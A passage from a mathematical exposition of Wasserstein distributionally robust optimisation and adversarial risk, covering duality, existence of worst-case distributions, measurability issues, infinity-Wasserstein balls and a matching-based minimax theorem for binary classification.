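The order p therefore determines which losses have a finite worst case. For f(x) = x² and order 1, L is infinite. A single distribution even attains this value when P̂ is a point mass at 0, for example any distribution with mean absolute value at most ρ and infinite variance. For order 2, the supremum of x² − λ(x − x̂)² is λx̂²/(λ − 1) when λ > 1. Writing s² for E_P̂[X̂²] and minimising over λ gives

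L(ρ) = (s + √ρ)².

If s > 0, the attacker reaches this value by multiplying every observation by 1 + √ρ/s. For observations at 0, 1, 2 and 4, a budget of 1 raises the expected loss from 5.25 to about 10.8. Gao and Kleywegt therefore advise choosing p large enough that the growth rate is finite.

Yue and colleagues turn this into an exact test for upper semicontinuous losses on proper metric spaces, those in which every closed ball is compact. Provided that E_P̂[d(X̂, x₀)^p] is finite, the worst-case expected loss is finite if and only if some constant C satisfies

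f(x) ≤ C(1 + d(x, x₀)^p) for all x.

Sufficiency follows from the triangle inequality. Every P in a Wasserstein ball of radius r around P̂ satisfies E_P[d(X, x₀)^p]^(1/p) ≤ r + E_P̂[d(X, x₀)^p]^(1/p), and this bounds the expected loss.

This test can fail if P̂ doesn't satisfy the moment condition. Let P̂ put mass proportional to 1/n² on each integer n ≥ 1, so its mean is infinite. Let f equal n at each point n + 1/2 and 0 everywhere else. This loss is upper semicontinuous, never exceeds |x|, and has a nominal expectation of 0. With p = 1 and any ρ > 0, the attacker can shift all the mass beyond a sufficiently large integer to the right by 1/2 within the budget. The expected loss is then proportional to the tail of the sum of n · 1/n², which diverges. The dual is also infinite, because φ_λ(n) ≥ n − λ/2 for every λ ≥ 0 and P̂ has an infinite mean.

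The dual formula gives a test for finiteness that needs no moments and works for any cost the formula covers. For ρ > 0, L(ρ) is finite if and only if E_P̂[φ_λ(X̂)] is finite for some λ. In the last example, this expectation is infinite for every λ, although κ = 1. Blanchet and Murthy show that the primal and dual values are both infinite if the ratio f(x)/(1 + c(x̂, x)) is unbounded in x for a set of starting points x̂ with positive probability.

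If the loss is unbounded below, its expectation under some P within the budget may take the form ∞ − ∞. Blanchet and Murthy leave such distributions out of the supremum. They show that this does not lower the supremum, because another distribution within the budget has at least as large an expected positive part and a finite expected negative part. Zhang and colleagues make the weaker assumption that E_P̂[f(X̂)] > −∞, which gives them a lower bound on L that they use in their Legendre transform argument.

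### When a worst-case distribution exists

The dual formula gives the value of the attacker's problem whether or not any distribution attains it. In the following examples, P̂ is a point mass at 0 and the data space is [0, ∞).

| Loss f(x) | Cost of moving from 0 to x | L(ρ), for ρ > 0 | A worst-case distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, x) | x | ρ | all mass at ρ |
| max(0, x − 1) | x | ρ | none |
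| max(0, x − 1) | x² | ρ/4 if ρ ≤ 4, otherwise √ρ − 1 | mass ρ/4 at 2 if ρ ≤ 4, otherwise all mass at √ρ |
| 1 if x ≥ 1, otherwise 0 | x | min(ρ, 1) | mass min(ρ, 1) at 1 |
| 1 if x > 1, otherwise 0 | x | min(ρ, 1) | none if ρ ≤ 1, otherwise all mass at ρ |
| 1 + x − 1/(1 + x) | x | 1 + ρ − 1/(1 + ρ) | all mass at ρ |
| 1 + x + 1/(1 + x) | x | 2 + ρ | none |

#### Discontinuous losses

For the indicator of x > 1 and ρ = 1, the attacker can move a mass of 1/(1 + δ) to the point 1 + δ. The expected loss is then 1/(1 + δ), which approaches 1 as δ shrinks to 0. An expected loss of exactly 1 would need all the mass to lie beyond 1, and the transport cost would then exceed 1. The dual objective, λ + max(0, 1 − λ), still has the correct minimum of 1, reached at every λ between 0 and 1.

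For indicator losses on Euclidean space, Gao and Kleywegt show that a set and its closure have the same worst-case probability, and that some distribution attains it for the closure. They also state this for ρ = 0 in their preprint, but the equality fails when P̂ is a point mass at 0 and the set is all x ≠ 0.

More generally, if the cost c is continuous and the budget ρ is positive, f has the same worst-case expected loss L as f̄, the smallest upper semicontinuous function that is at least f. The value f̄(x) is the largest limit of f along any sequence that approaches x, including the constant sequence. Since c is continuous, replacing f with f̄ does not change the supremum of f(x) − λc(x̂, x) over x, so both functions have the same φ_λ. By the dual formula, they then have the same L. If f is not upper semicontinuous, however, a worst-case distribution may not exist.

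#### Loss that escapes to infinity

For f(x) = max(0, x − 1) and cost x, the attacker can push the expected loss towards ρ but never reach it, by sending a shrinking mass m ever farther away. Yue and colleagues analyse such cases through weak convergence, under which the expectation of every bounded continuous function converges. As m shrinks, the attacked distributions converge weakly to the point mass at 0, which lies in the Wasserstein ball but has an expected loss of 0.

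Yue and colleagues prove that the Wasserstein ball is weakly compact if the space is proper and P̂ has a finite p-th moment, so every sequence in the ball has a subsequence that converges weakly to a member of the ball. By Markov's inequality, the mass beyond distance R is at most a constant divided by R, uniformly over the ball, so mass cannot escape to infinity. In the example, though, the contribution of a vanishing mass to the expected loss does not tend to zero.

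This cannot happen when the loss grows more slowly than the cost. Suppose f is upper semicontinuous and f(x) ≤ C(1 + d(x, x₀)^q) for some q < p. Then, for every distribution in the ball, the part of the expected loss that comes from beyond distance R is at most of order R^(−(p − q)). Yue and colleagues conclude that a worst-case distribution exists. In the third row of the table, the loss is still max(0, x − 1), but the cost is squared distance, which grows faster, so a worst case exists for every budget.

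This condition is easy to check but not necessary, as the first row shows. When the loss grows at the same order as the cost, one has to compare the minimising multiplier λ* with κ, as in Gao and Kleywegt's criterion. The last two losses in the table both have κ = 1. For 1 + x − 1/(1 + x), λ* = 1 + 1/(1 + ρ)², which exceeds κ, and a worst case exists.

For the loss 1 + x + 1/(1 + x), the only minimiser is λ* = κ = 1, and the only best destination at that multiplier is 0. Keeping all the mass there uses none of the budget, so no worst case exists. The preprint by Gao and Kleywegt gives the point mass at ρ as the worst case, with value 1 + ρ + 1/(1 + ρ). That value is too low, because moving a small mass far away brings the expected loss arbitrarily close to 2 + ρ.

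Another test does not require solving the dual. If leaving the mass in place is optimal at multiplier κ for almost every observation, then λ* = κ for every budget. Otherwise, as Gao and Kleywegt prove, λ* > κ for all sufficiently small budgets, and a worst case exists for each of them.

Whether a worst-case distribution exists also depends on where the data lie. Let P̂ put mass 1/2 at 0 and 1/2 at 2, with f(x) = max(0, x − 1) and cost |x̂ − x|. The attacker can now move the mass at 2 to 2 + 2ρ, which uses the whole budget and gives an expected loss of 1/2 + ρ. The dual objective has the same value at λ = 1, so the resulting distribution is a worst case. For this loss and cost, a single observation in the region where the loss has slope 1 is enough for a worst case to exist.

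#### Spaces whose closed balls are not compact

A worst-case distribution may not exist if closed balls are not compact, but the duality equality does not require compactness. Let the data space be the points 0, 1, 2, …, with distance 1 between any two distinct points. This space is Polish, but the closed ball of radius 1 is the whole infinite set and is not compact. Let P̂ be a point mass at 0, let f(0) = 0 and f(n) = 1 − 1/n for n ≥ 1, and take the distance as the cost.

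With ρ = 1/2, the attacker can move half the mass to a point n, which gives an expected loss of (1 − 1/n)/2. The supremum is 1/2, and the dual gives the same value at λ = 1. No distribution attains the supremum, although f is bounded and continuous. Gao and Kleywegt state their existence criterion for Euclidean space and extend it to Polish spaces in which finitely many balls of any given radius can cover each bounded set. The example violates that condition because the space is bounded but no finite number of balls of radius 1/2 covers it.

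Yue and colleagues also extend the bound of N + 1 points to observations with unequal weights, provided the growth condition for existence holds. They write the attacker's problem as a linear programme over transport plans. One constraint for each of the N observations fixes the mass that leaves it, and one more limits the transport cost. As in a finite linear programme with N + 1 constraints, some optimal solution has at most N + 1 positive entries.

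### Which properties of the cost matter

The condition c(x, x) = 0 means that the attacker can always leave the data unchanged, so the set of permitted distributions is never empty and L(ρ) is at least the nominal loss. The dual formula does not require c to be symmetric or to satisfy the triangle inequality, although the finiteness test of Yue and colleagues uses the triangle inequality.

A lower semicontinuous cost guarantees that an optimal coupling exists, and Blanchet and Murthy use this to rewrite the attacker's problem as a maximisation over transport plans. Strong duality does not depend on lower semicontinuity of the cost, since nearly optimal couplings suffice, but the existence of a worst-case distribution can. Take a point mass at 0, the continuous loss max(0, 1 − |x − 1|) and ρ = 1. Let c(x̂, x) = |x̂ − x|, except that c(0, 1) = 5. The attacker can bring the expected loss arbitrarily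 close to 1 by moving all the mass to 1 − δ for small δ > 0, but cannot attain 1, because that would require moving all the mass to 1 at a transport cost of 5, which exceeds ρ.

Zhang and colleagues also allow infinite costs, with the convention that 0 · ∞ = ∞, so that a forbidden move stays forbidden when λ = 0. If the cost is 0 up to distance ε and ∞ beyond it, φ_λ(x̂) is the highest loss within distance ε of x̂ for every λ ≥ 0. The dual objective is then λρ plus the adversarial risk, so its minimum is at λ = 0. Without the convention, φ_0 would be the supremum of f over the whole space, and in general no multiplier would attain the infimum. The assumptions in the 2017 version by Blanchet and Murthy exclude this cost both because it is infinite for some moves and because it is zero for some moves between distinct points.

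Separating the cost from the topology of the data space can also help. Let c(x̂, x) = 1 for every x ≠ x̂, so that only the amount of mass moved matters. Gao and Kleywegt note that the Wasserstein distance of order 1 then equals the total variation distance. The real line with c as its metric is not separable, because uncountably many points lie at distance 1 from one another, so it is not Polish. But with its usual topology the line is Polish and c is lower semicontinuous, so Blanchet and Murthy's theorem applies for upper semicontinuous losses.

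For this cost, φ_λ(x̂) is the larger of f(x̂) and sup f − λ. If f is the indicator of a non-empty set A, then L(ρ) = min(1, P̂(A) + ρ), however far A lies from the data. An unbounded loss always gives an infinite value. Because the cost is discontinuous, f and f̄ can have different worst-case expected losses. If P̂ is a point mass at 0 and f is the indicator of x ≠ 0, then L(ρ) = ρ for ρ ≤ 1, but f̄ is 1 everywhere, so its worst-case expected loss is 1.

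### Measurability and the data space

For a general function h(x̂, x), which in the dual formula is f(x) − λc(x̂, x), the interchangeability principle requires that sup_x h(x̂, x) be measurable with respect to P̂ and that

E_P̂[sup_x h(X̂, x)] = sup_γ E_γ[h(X̂, X)],

where γ ranges over all joint distributions with first marginal P̂.

#### Projection and selection

φ_λ can fail to be measurable even when f and c are measurable. The set of starting points x̂ with φ_λ(x̂) > t is the projection onto the first coordinate of the set of pairs (x̂, x) with f(x) − λc(x̂, x) > t, and the projection of a Borel set in the plane need not be a Borel set. The condition of measurable projection is that such projections are at least measurable with respect to P̂, meaning that each differs from a measurable set only by a subset of a set of probability zero.

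The attacker must also combine the choices at each starting point into a single plan. Suppose that each starting point x̂ has a non-empty set E(x̂) of acceptable destinations, and that the pairs (x̂, x) with x in E(x̂) form a measurable set. Ordinary measurable selection requires a measurable map T with T(x̂) in E(x̂) for every x̂. Zhang and colleagues need only a weak version, in which some joint distribution with first marginal P̂ puts all its mass on the acceptable pairs, so the attacker may choose destinations at random.

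The functions h that arise in the dual formula satisfy h(x̂, x) ≤ h(x, x), because c is non-negative and c(x, x) = 0. Zhang and colleagues call such functions diagonally dominant and define diagonally dominant sets of pairs in the same way. They prove that the interchangeability principle holds for all measurable diagonally dominant functions if and only if measurable projection and weak measurable selection hold for diagonally dominant sets.

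Both conditions follow from applying the principle to particular functions h. For projection, let h be 1 on a set A of pairs and 0 elsewhere. Then sup_x h(x̂, x) is the indicator of the projection of A, and the principle implies that it is measurable. For selection, let h be 0 on the acceptable pairs and −∞ elsewhere. Every starting point has an acceptable destination, so the left side of the principle is 0. Each plan on the right gives either 0 or −∞, so at least one gives 0, and that plan puts all its mass on acceptable pairs.

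#### Why the principle is necessary

The proof by Legendre transforms needs the principle only to replace M(λ) with E_P̂[φ_λ(X̂)]. Here M(λ) is the highest expected loss minus the transport penalty, and E_P̂[φ_λ(X̂)] is at least M(λ) whenever it is defined.

Both functions are convex and lower semicontinuous in λ, so their Legendre transforms determine them uniquely. The usual dual therefore gives the correct L(ρ) for every ρ > 0 only if the two functions agree for every λ > 0. This agreement is the interchangeability principle. Otherwise, the dual overstates the worst-case expected loss at some budget ρ > 0. For equality at a single budget, the functions need to agree only at a multiplier that minimises the usual dual.

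The following example shows what can go wrong. Let N be a subset of [0, 1] that is not Lebesgue measurable. The data space consists of the interval [0, 1] and a separate copy of N, and P̂ is uniform on the interval. The loss is 1 on the copy and 0 on the interval. Moving from a point s of the interval to the copy of s costs 1, and every other move between distinct points costs 3. For 0 < λ < 1,

φ_λ(s) = 1 − λ if s is in N, and max(0, 1 − 3λ) if it is not.

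This function is not measurable, so its expectation under P̂ does not exist and the right side of the dual formula is undefined. The loss is continuous, and the cost is finite, lower semicontinuous and zero only between identical points. The example satisfies all of Blanchet and Murthy's assumptions except that its data space is not Polish.

#### Spaces on which the principle holds

The measurability conditions hold trivially for an empirical distribution P̂. Everything outside the finitely many observations has probability zero, so every set of starting points and every choice of destinations is measurable with respect to P̂. The theorems by Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, by Zhao and Guan, and by Zhen, Kuhn and Wiesemann all fall under this case.

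On a Polish space, classical theorems guarantee both measurable projection and ordinary measurable selection for Borel sets, whatever the nominal distribution. The projection of a Borel set may not be Borel, but it is measurable with respect to every Borel probability distribution. Polish spaces include Euclidean space and the path spaces in the insurance example. Zhang and colleagues note that the same theorems hold on Suslin spaces, which are continuous images of Borel sets in Polish spaces.

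An assumption on the cost can replace the assumption on the space. For c = d^p on any metric space, Zhang and colleagues prove the interchangeability principle whenever P̂ is tight, meaning that for every ε > 0 some compact set contains all but ε of its mass. In the example with the set N, suppose that moving from s in the interval to the copy of t costs 1 + |s − t|, and that distances within each part are the usual ones. This cost is a metric, and φ_λ(s) now depends on the distance from s to N, which is continuous in s, so the difficulty no longer arises.

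The result for tight distributions also allows losses that are not Borel, provided that they are measurable with respect to P̂. Zhang and colleagues use this for Markov decision processes, where the loss at one stage includes the next stage's value function, which is an infimum over actions and need not be Borel. Earlier work often avoided this problem by assuming finitely or countably many states. Zhang and colleagues extend the dual formula to general Borel state spaces by applying duality one stage at a time, starting from the last.

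## Adversarial risk as a worst case over an infinity-Wasserstein ball

Adversarial risk R(ε), an average of pointwise suprema of the loss, can fail to equal the worst-case expected loss over an infinity-Wasserstein ball for two technical reasons. The pointwise supremum may not be measurable, in which case its average does not exist. And a distribution P can lie within W∞ distance ε of P̂ even though every coupling of the two moves some mass farther than ε. Both problems have a solution for Borel losses on a Polish space with its own metric, which covers the usual settings in machine learning.

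### Four definitions

Pydi and Jog compare four definitions of adversarial risk from the literature. In all four, the attacker changes inputs but not labels, so each definition applies separately to the inputs with each label.

- Pointwise supremum: R(ε) = E_P̂[sup { f(x) : d(X̂, x) ≤ ε }].
- Measurable maps: the supremum of E_P̂[f(m(X̂))] over measurable maps m with d(x̂, m(x̂)) ≤ ε for almost every x̂.
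- Markov kernels: the same, except that the attacker chooses a probability distribution over destinations for each x̂ and draws the destination at random.
- W∞ balls: R_∞(ε) = sup { E_P[f(X)] : W∞(P̂, P) ≤ ε }.

A map is a deterministic kernel, and a kernel together with P̂ gives a coupling that moves no mass farther than ε. The value for maps is therefore at most the value for kernels, which is at most R_∞(ε). The value for kernels is also at most R(ε), because the loss at any point within ε of x̂ is at most the supremum over all such points.

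In classification, f is often the indicator of an error set A. The supremum is then 1 exactly when the closed ball of radius ε around x̂ contains a point of A. Equivalently, x̂ belongs to the expansion A ⊕ ε, the union of all closed balls of radius ε centred at points of A, so R(ε) = P̂(A ⊕ ε). With two classes, suppose that a classifier assigns label 1 on a set A and label 0 on its complement Aᶜ. If a fraction π of the data has label 0, and p₀ and p₁ are the input distributions for the two labels, the adversarial risk is

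π p₀(A ⊕ ε) + (1 − π) p₁(Aᶜ ⊕ ε).

All four definitions compare the prediction at the moved input with the label of the original input. A classifier that makes no errors on unperturbed data can therefore have positive adversarial risk. If all inputs of class 0 are at 0, all inputs of class 1 are at 1 and ε = 1/2, the attacker can move either class to 1/2, where every deterministic classifier gets one of them wrong. Zero risk is possible when the supports of the two classes are more than 2ε apart. Pydi and Jog set aside other definitions that count an attack only if it changes the prediction, or only if the prediction is wrong for the true label of the moved input.

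### Expansions that are not Borel sets

A union of uncountably many closed balls need not be a Borel set, even if the set of their centres is. *On the existence and uniqueness of p-harmonious functions* (2012) gives an example in three dimensions, which Pydi and Jog adapt to any ε > 0. They start with a Borel set S in the square [−ε, ε]² whose projection S₁ onto the first coordinate is not Borel. The map (s, t) ↦ (s, t, √(ε² − t²)) bends the square into a half-cylinder of radius ε around the first coordinate axis, and the image A of S is still Borel. A point (u, 0, 0) on the axis is at distance √((u − s)² + ε²) from the image of (s, t), so it is within ε exactly when u = s. The expansion A ⊕ ε therefore meets the axis exactly in S₁, so it is not Borel.

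This cannot happen on the real line, because a union of closed intervals of length 2ε is an open set plus at most countably many endpoints.

#### Universal measurability

The most general repair enlarges the class of measurable sets. A ⊕ ε is the projection onto the first coordinate of the set of pairs (x̂, x) with d(x̂, x) ≤ ε and x in A. This set of pairs is Borel, so on a Polish space A ⊕ ε is measurable with respect to every Borel probability distribution, by the earlier projection theorem. Sets with this property form the universal σ-algebra. P̂ extends to this σ-algebra, so P̂(A ⊕ ε) is well defined.

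For a general loss f, the supremum of f over the closed ball around x exceeds t exactly when x lies in the expansion of {f > t}. R(ε) is therefore well defined for every Borel loss with E_P̂[f(X̂)] > −∞. Pydi and Jog allow a larger class, the upper semi-analytic losses, for which each set {f > t} is a continuous image of a Borel set.

#### Lebesgue measurability

In Euclidean space, Pydi and Jog also prove that the set of points at distance exactly ε from A has Lebesgue measure zero. Let e be such a point and 0 < r ≤ ε. The ball of radius r/4 centred a distance r/2 from e, towards a nearly closest point of A, contains only points closer than ε to A. A fixed fraction of every small ball around e therefore lies outside the set of points at distance exactly ε. By Lebesgue's density theorem, a set with this property at every point has measure zero. Hence A ⊕ ε differs from the open set {x : d(x,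 A) < ε} only by a set of measure zero, so it is Lebesgue measurable.

This ensures that P̂(A ⊕ ε) is defined when P̂ has a density, but not in general. Pydi and Jog state their theorem for every P̂, but an example in the plane contradicts it. Let P̂ be uniform on the segment [0, 1] × {0}, let N be a subset of [0, 1] that is not Lebesgue measurable, and let A = N × {ε}. Since A lies on a line, it is Lebesgue measurable with measure zero. Its expansion A ⊕ ε intersects the segment exactly in N × {0}, so P̂(A ⊕ ε) is undefined.

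#### Open balls and closed expansions

Two other repairs change the problem slightly. *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2021) uses open balls, so the attacker must move each input by strictly less than ε. A union of open balls is open, which removes the difficulty, and *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2024) makes the same choice for this reason. The alternative is the closed expansion {x : d(x, A) ≤ ε}, where d(x, A) is the infimum of the distances from x to points of A. On the real line with A = (0, 1], all three expansions differ:

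| Expansion of A | For A = (0, 1] | Borel for every Borel A? | Probability under P̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| d(x, A) < ε | (−ε, 1 + ε) | yes | limit of R from below ε |
| A ⊕ ε | (−ε, 1 + ε] | no | R(ε) |
| d(x, A) ≤ ε | [−ε, 1 + ε] | yes | limit of R from above ε |

The last column follows from continuity of probability, because the open expansion is the union of the sets A ⊕ (ε − δ) over small δ > 0 and the closed expansion is the intersection of the sets A ⊕ (ε + δ). All three probabilities agree unless R jumps at ε, and if P̂ has a density on Euclidean space, they agree for every ε > 0. The models with open and closed balls can give different values, and *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification* (2023) notes that the lowest risk over all classifiers can also differ between them.

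The closed expansion of the error set A can include points from which the attacker cannot reach A. With the earlier observations at 0, 1, 2 and 4, errors only for x > 3, and ε = 1, the closed expansion is [2, ∞). It contains the observation at 2, although no point within distance 1 of 2 is an error. Using the closed expansion therefore gives a risk of 1/2 instead of the correct 1/4.

Zhang and colleagues use a closed expansion in this way for a chance constraint, which requires an unsafe set A to have probability at most β under every distribution in the ball. For an infinity-Wasserstein ball, they reduce the constraint to P̂(d(X̂, A) ≤ ε) ≤ β. This reduction is exact for closed A in Euclidean space, but for the open set A = {x > 3} with β = 1/4 in the example, their condition fails even though every distribution in the ball satisfies the constraint.

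### The pointwise formula as a special case of the dual

The general dual formula covers a per-point budget through the cost

c_ε(x̂, x) = 0 if d(x̂, x) ≤ ε, and ∞ otherwise.

Under this cost, every transport plan has an expected cost of either 0 or ∞. The transport cost of P is therefore 0 if some coupling of P̂ and P moves no mass farther than ε, and ∞ if none does. Every finite budget ρ > 0 permits the same distributions. On the dual side, the objective has its minimum, R(ε), at λ = 0, as in the earlier discussion of infinite costs. The dual formula then becomes

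sup { E_P[f(X)] : some coupling of P̂ and P moves no mass farther than ε } = R(ε).

This holds on a Polish space, where the interchangeability principle always holds, for every Borel loss with E_P̂[f(X̂)] > −∞. Every coupling on such a space also comes from a Markov kernel, so the definitions by kernels and by pointwise suprema agree.

Pydi and Jog prove the lower bound directly, and their argument also covers maps. For any δ > 0, a measurable selection theorem gives a map m_δ that moves no point farther than ε and satisfies f(m_δ(x̂)) ≥ sup { f(x) : d(x̂, x) ≤ ε } − δ for every x̂ at which the supremum is finite. Averaging over P̂ shows that maps achieve at least R(ε) − δ. Their theorem includes maps and kernels only for upper semicontinuous losses, but the proof needs this condition only to find a map that attains the supremum.

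An attacker with an average budget can benefit from randomising where each observation moves. In the earlier two-point example with observations at 0 and 2, errors at x ≥ 3 and ρ = 1, the worst case splits the mass at 0 and gives an expected loss of 2/3. An attacker restricted to maps must move all the mass at 0 or none of it. Moving all of it would take a budget of 3/2, so this attacker can move only the mass at 2, for an expected loss of 1/2. An attacker with a per-point budget has no reason to split mass, because moving one observation doesn't reduce the budget for another.

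If the loss takes only the values 0 and 1, some map attains the supremum for every Borel error set, because a loss value within 1/2 of the supremum must equal it. For example, if ε = 3/2 and errors occur exactly when x > 3, the attacker can move the observation at 2 to 3.2, where the loss is 1.

For other upper semicontinuous losses, Pydi and Jog's existence proof also relies on closed balls being compact, which holds in Euclidean space but not in every Polish space. In the earlier example with points 0, 1, 2, … at distance 1 from one another, the adversarial risk at ε = 1 is 1, but no distribution attains it.

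### W∞ at most ε, but no coupling within ε

The formula above constrains the coupling, whereas R_∞(ε) constrains W∞(P̂, P), which is an infimum over couplings. If this infimum equals ε and no coupling attains it, P belongs to the infinity-Wasserstein ball even though no attack within ε can produce it.

The possible error is limited. If W∞(P̂, P) ≤ ε, then for every δ > 0 some coupling moves no mass farther than ε + δ, and so

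R(ε) ≤ R_∞(ε) ≤ R(ε + δ).

The two risks can therefore differ only at budgets ε where R is not right-continuous. Since R is nondecreasing, there are at most countably many such budgets.

Zhang and colleagues study this question with a general cost function c in place of the distance. They define the maximum transport cost of P as the infimum, over couplings, of the largest cost of any move, ignoring moves of probability zero. With a strict constraint there is no gap, because if the infimum is below ε, some coupling has a maximum cost below ε. Given interchangeability, the worst-case expected loss is then E_P̂[sup { f(x) : c(X̂, x) < ε }].

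#### A counterexample on the unit square

With a non-strict constraint, equality can fail even when c is a metric. In the counterexample by Zhang and colleagues, the data space is the unit square, P̂ is uniform on the left edge, and the loss is 1 on the right edge and 0 elsewhere. The cost of moving between distinct points (x₁, x₂) and (y₁, y₂) is

- 101 + |x₁ − y₁| if the heights x₂ and y₂ are equal;
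- 100 + |x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| if they differ.

All costs between distinct points lie between 100 and 102, so the triangle inequality holds. Moving straight across from the left edge to the right edge costs 102, and crossing with a change of height h > 0 costs 101 + h. Every crossing therefore costs more than 101, so the pointwise formula gives 0 when the per-point budget is exactly 101.

Now let P be uniform on the right edge. We can transport P̂ to P by dividing the left edge into an even number of segments of length h and exchanging neighbouring segments while crossing. Every point then changes height by h, so every move costs 101 + h. Since h can be arbitrarily small, the maximum transport cost of P is 101. P therefore satisfies the constraint, and its expected loss is 1. The worst-case expected loss and the pointwise formula differ only at budget 101, where the first is 1 and the second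 is 0.

The example depends on P̂ having infinitely many starting points. With finitely many observations, the two constraints coincide for every measurable cost. *Concave Certificates* (2026) covers the case where the cost is a distance by splitting P into one piece per observation, each contained in a ball of radius slightly more than ε around that observation. For a general cost, the argument uses the share of P's mass at each point x that comes from observation i. These shares lie between 0 and 1, so a subsequence converges weakly as the excess over ε shrinks to zero. The limiting shares are zero wherever c(x̂_i, x) > ε, and they define a coupling within the budget.

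#### Continuous costs

Zhang and colleagues prove that on a Polish space with a continuous, finite cost the gap disappears for every nominal distribution. Suppose that P has maximum transport cost at most ε, and choose couplings γ_n of P̂ and P in which no move costs more than ε + 1/n. Both marginals are fixed, so for any δ > 0 a single compact set carries all but δ of the mass of every γ_n. By Prokhorov's theorem, a subsequence converges weakly to some γ, which is again a coupling of P̂ and P. The function

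g(x̂, x) = min(1, max(0, c(x̂, x) − ε))

is bounded and continuous, and its expectation under γ_n is at most 1/n. Its expectation under γ is therefore 0, which means that γ moves no mass at a cost above ε.

The same argument works for lower semicontinuous costs, because it only requires the set of pairs with cost at most ε + δ to be closed for each δ > 0. The counterexample violates this condition under the usual topology of the square, where a tiny change of height lowers the cost of a horizontal move by almost 1. The cost is continuous in the metric topology it generates, but the square is not separable in that topology, since any two distinct points are at least 100 apart.

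The metric of a Polish space is continuous, so R(ε) = R_∞(ε) for every Borel loss with E_P̂[f(X̂)] > −∞, and all four definitions agree. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, prove the equality on Euclidean space. They also prove a converse, in which adversarial risks determine the distance. W∞(P̂, P) is the infimum of all ε for which

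E_P[h(X)] ≤ E_P̂[sup { h(x) : ‖x − X̂‖ ≤ ε }]

holds for every bounded continuous function h. For any P outside the ball of radius ε, there is thus a bounded continuous loss with a higher expectation under P than its adversarial risk at ε. No larger set of distributions would give the same worst case for all such losses.

### Why a per-point budget breaks concavity

With mass 1/2 at 0, mass 1/2 at 2 and errors at x ≥ 3, the average and per-point budgets give the following values:

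| Budget | Average budget (p = 1) | Per-point, moves of at most ε | Per-point, moves of less than ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An attack that moves every point by at most ε also moves points by at most ε on average, so R(ε) ≤ L(ε) when p = 1. L rises continuously in straight segments of decreasing slope, while R is constant except for jumps at ε = 1 and ε = 3.

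The proof that L is concave mixes two attacks and uses the fact that the average cost of the mixture is the average of their costs. The maximum distance does not average in this way. At ε = 1 the attacker moves the mass at 2 to 3, and at ε = 3 moves everything to 3. An equal mixture of the two resulting distributions has mass 1/4 at 0 and 3/4 at 3, so its expected loss is 3/4. Its average transport cost is 5/4, halfway between 1/2 and 2. Its W∞ distance from P̂ is 3, although the average of the two budgets is 2, because a quarter of the mass travels from 0 to 3. The attacker therefore cannot use this mixture at ε = 2, where the adversarial risk is only 1/2.

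For the same reason, a penalty on the maximum distance does not give an exact dual. Zhang and colleagues show that the highest value of E_P[f(X)] − λW∞(P̂, P) is the supremum of R(s) − λs over s ≥ 0. Adding λε and minimising over λ gives the value at ε of the lowest concave function above R, which can exceed R(ε). In the example at ε = 2, the minimum is 3/4, reached at λ = 1/4, but the true value is 1/2. The exact formula avoids this problem by building ε into the cost function c_ε, so the multiplier applies only to the budget ρ, whose value does not matter.

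A smooth nominal distribution removes the jumps in adversarial risk but does not make it concave in ε. If P̂ is uniform on [0, 1] and errors still occur at x ≥ 3, the adversarial risk is 0 up to ε = 2 and then rises linearly to 1 at ε = 3, so its slope increases at 2. With p = 1, the worst-case expected loss for the same P̂ is positive for every ρ > 0, because the attacker can use the whole budget to move the probability mass nearest to 3.

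For a closed error set in Euclidean space and p = 1, the multiplier λ* relates the budget ρ for average movement to a limit on how far each point can move. If λ* > 0, then by the earlier threshold rule all mass closer than 1/λ* to the error set moves, and no mass farther than 1/λ* does. L(ρ) therefore lies between the adversarial risk with moves of less than 1/λ* and the adversarial risk with moves of at most 1/λ*. In the example with ρ = 1, λ* = 1/3, these two risks are 1/2 and 1, and L(1) = 2/3.

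## Minimax theorems for two classes

When there are two classes and the learner may use any measurable classifier, the best guarantee against a per-point budget ε depends only on how closely an attacker can pair one class with the other. Let half the data come from each class, with input distributions p₀ and p₁, and let the learner predict label 1 on a set A and label 0 elsewhere. The optimal adversarial risk is

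R*(ε) = inf_A ½[p₀(A ⊕ ε) + p₁(Aᶜ ⊕ ε)] = ½[1 − D_ε(p₀, p₁)],

where D_ε(p₀, p₁) is the least probability, over all couplings of p₀ and p₁, that the paired points lie more than 2ε apart. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved this result, and Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, gave a simpler proof. The coupling here joins the two classes to each other, not the data to an attacked version of the data.

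One direction, the lower bound on R*(ε), has a short proof. Two inputs from different classes are confusable if some point lies within ε of both. In Euclidean space, this means they are at most 2ε apart, since their midpoint then lies within ε of each. The attacker can move either input to the shared point, which the classifier gives only one label, so the classifier errs on at least one of the two. For any coupling, the two classes' error probabilities therefore add up to at least the probability of a confusable pair, which gives R*(ε) ≥ ½[1 − D_ε(p₀, p₁)].

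This bound also holds for randomised classifiers. If the classifier assigns label 1 to the shared point with probability q, the attacker can cause an error with probability at least q on the class-0 input and at least 1 − q on the class-1 input.

### Proof by matching for finitely many points

Suppose each class has n equally weighted points, and let each point be a vertex of a graph with an edge between every confusable pair. Every edge joins points from different classes, so the graph is bipartite. A matching is a set of edges, no two of which share a vertex, and a vertex cover is a set of vertices that contains an endpoint of every edge. Let m be the size of the largest matching.

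Every coupling of two uniform distributions on n points is a mixture of one-to-one pairings, so some one-to-one pairing is optimal. A one-to-one pairing has at most m confusable pairs, and extending a largest matching to a full pairing achieves m. So D_ε = 1 − m/n and R*(ε) = m/(2n). Any classifier makes at least one error on each of the m disjoint confusable pairs, and therefore at least m errors among the 2n points.

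The learner can limit the errors to m by using König's theorem, which states that the smallest vertex cover of a bipartite graph has as many vertices as the largest matching has edges. The learner ignores the m points in a smallest cover, so no remaining class-0 point is confusable with a remaining class-1 point. It then predicts label 0 within ε of each remaining class-0 point and label 1 everywhere else. The attacker cannot move a remaining class-0 point out of the label-0 region or a remaining class-1 point into it, so only the m ignored points can produce errors.

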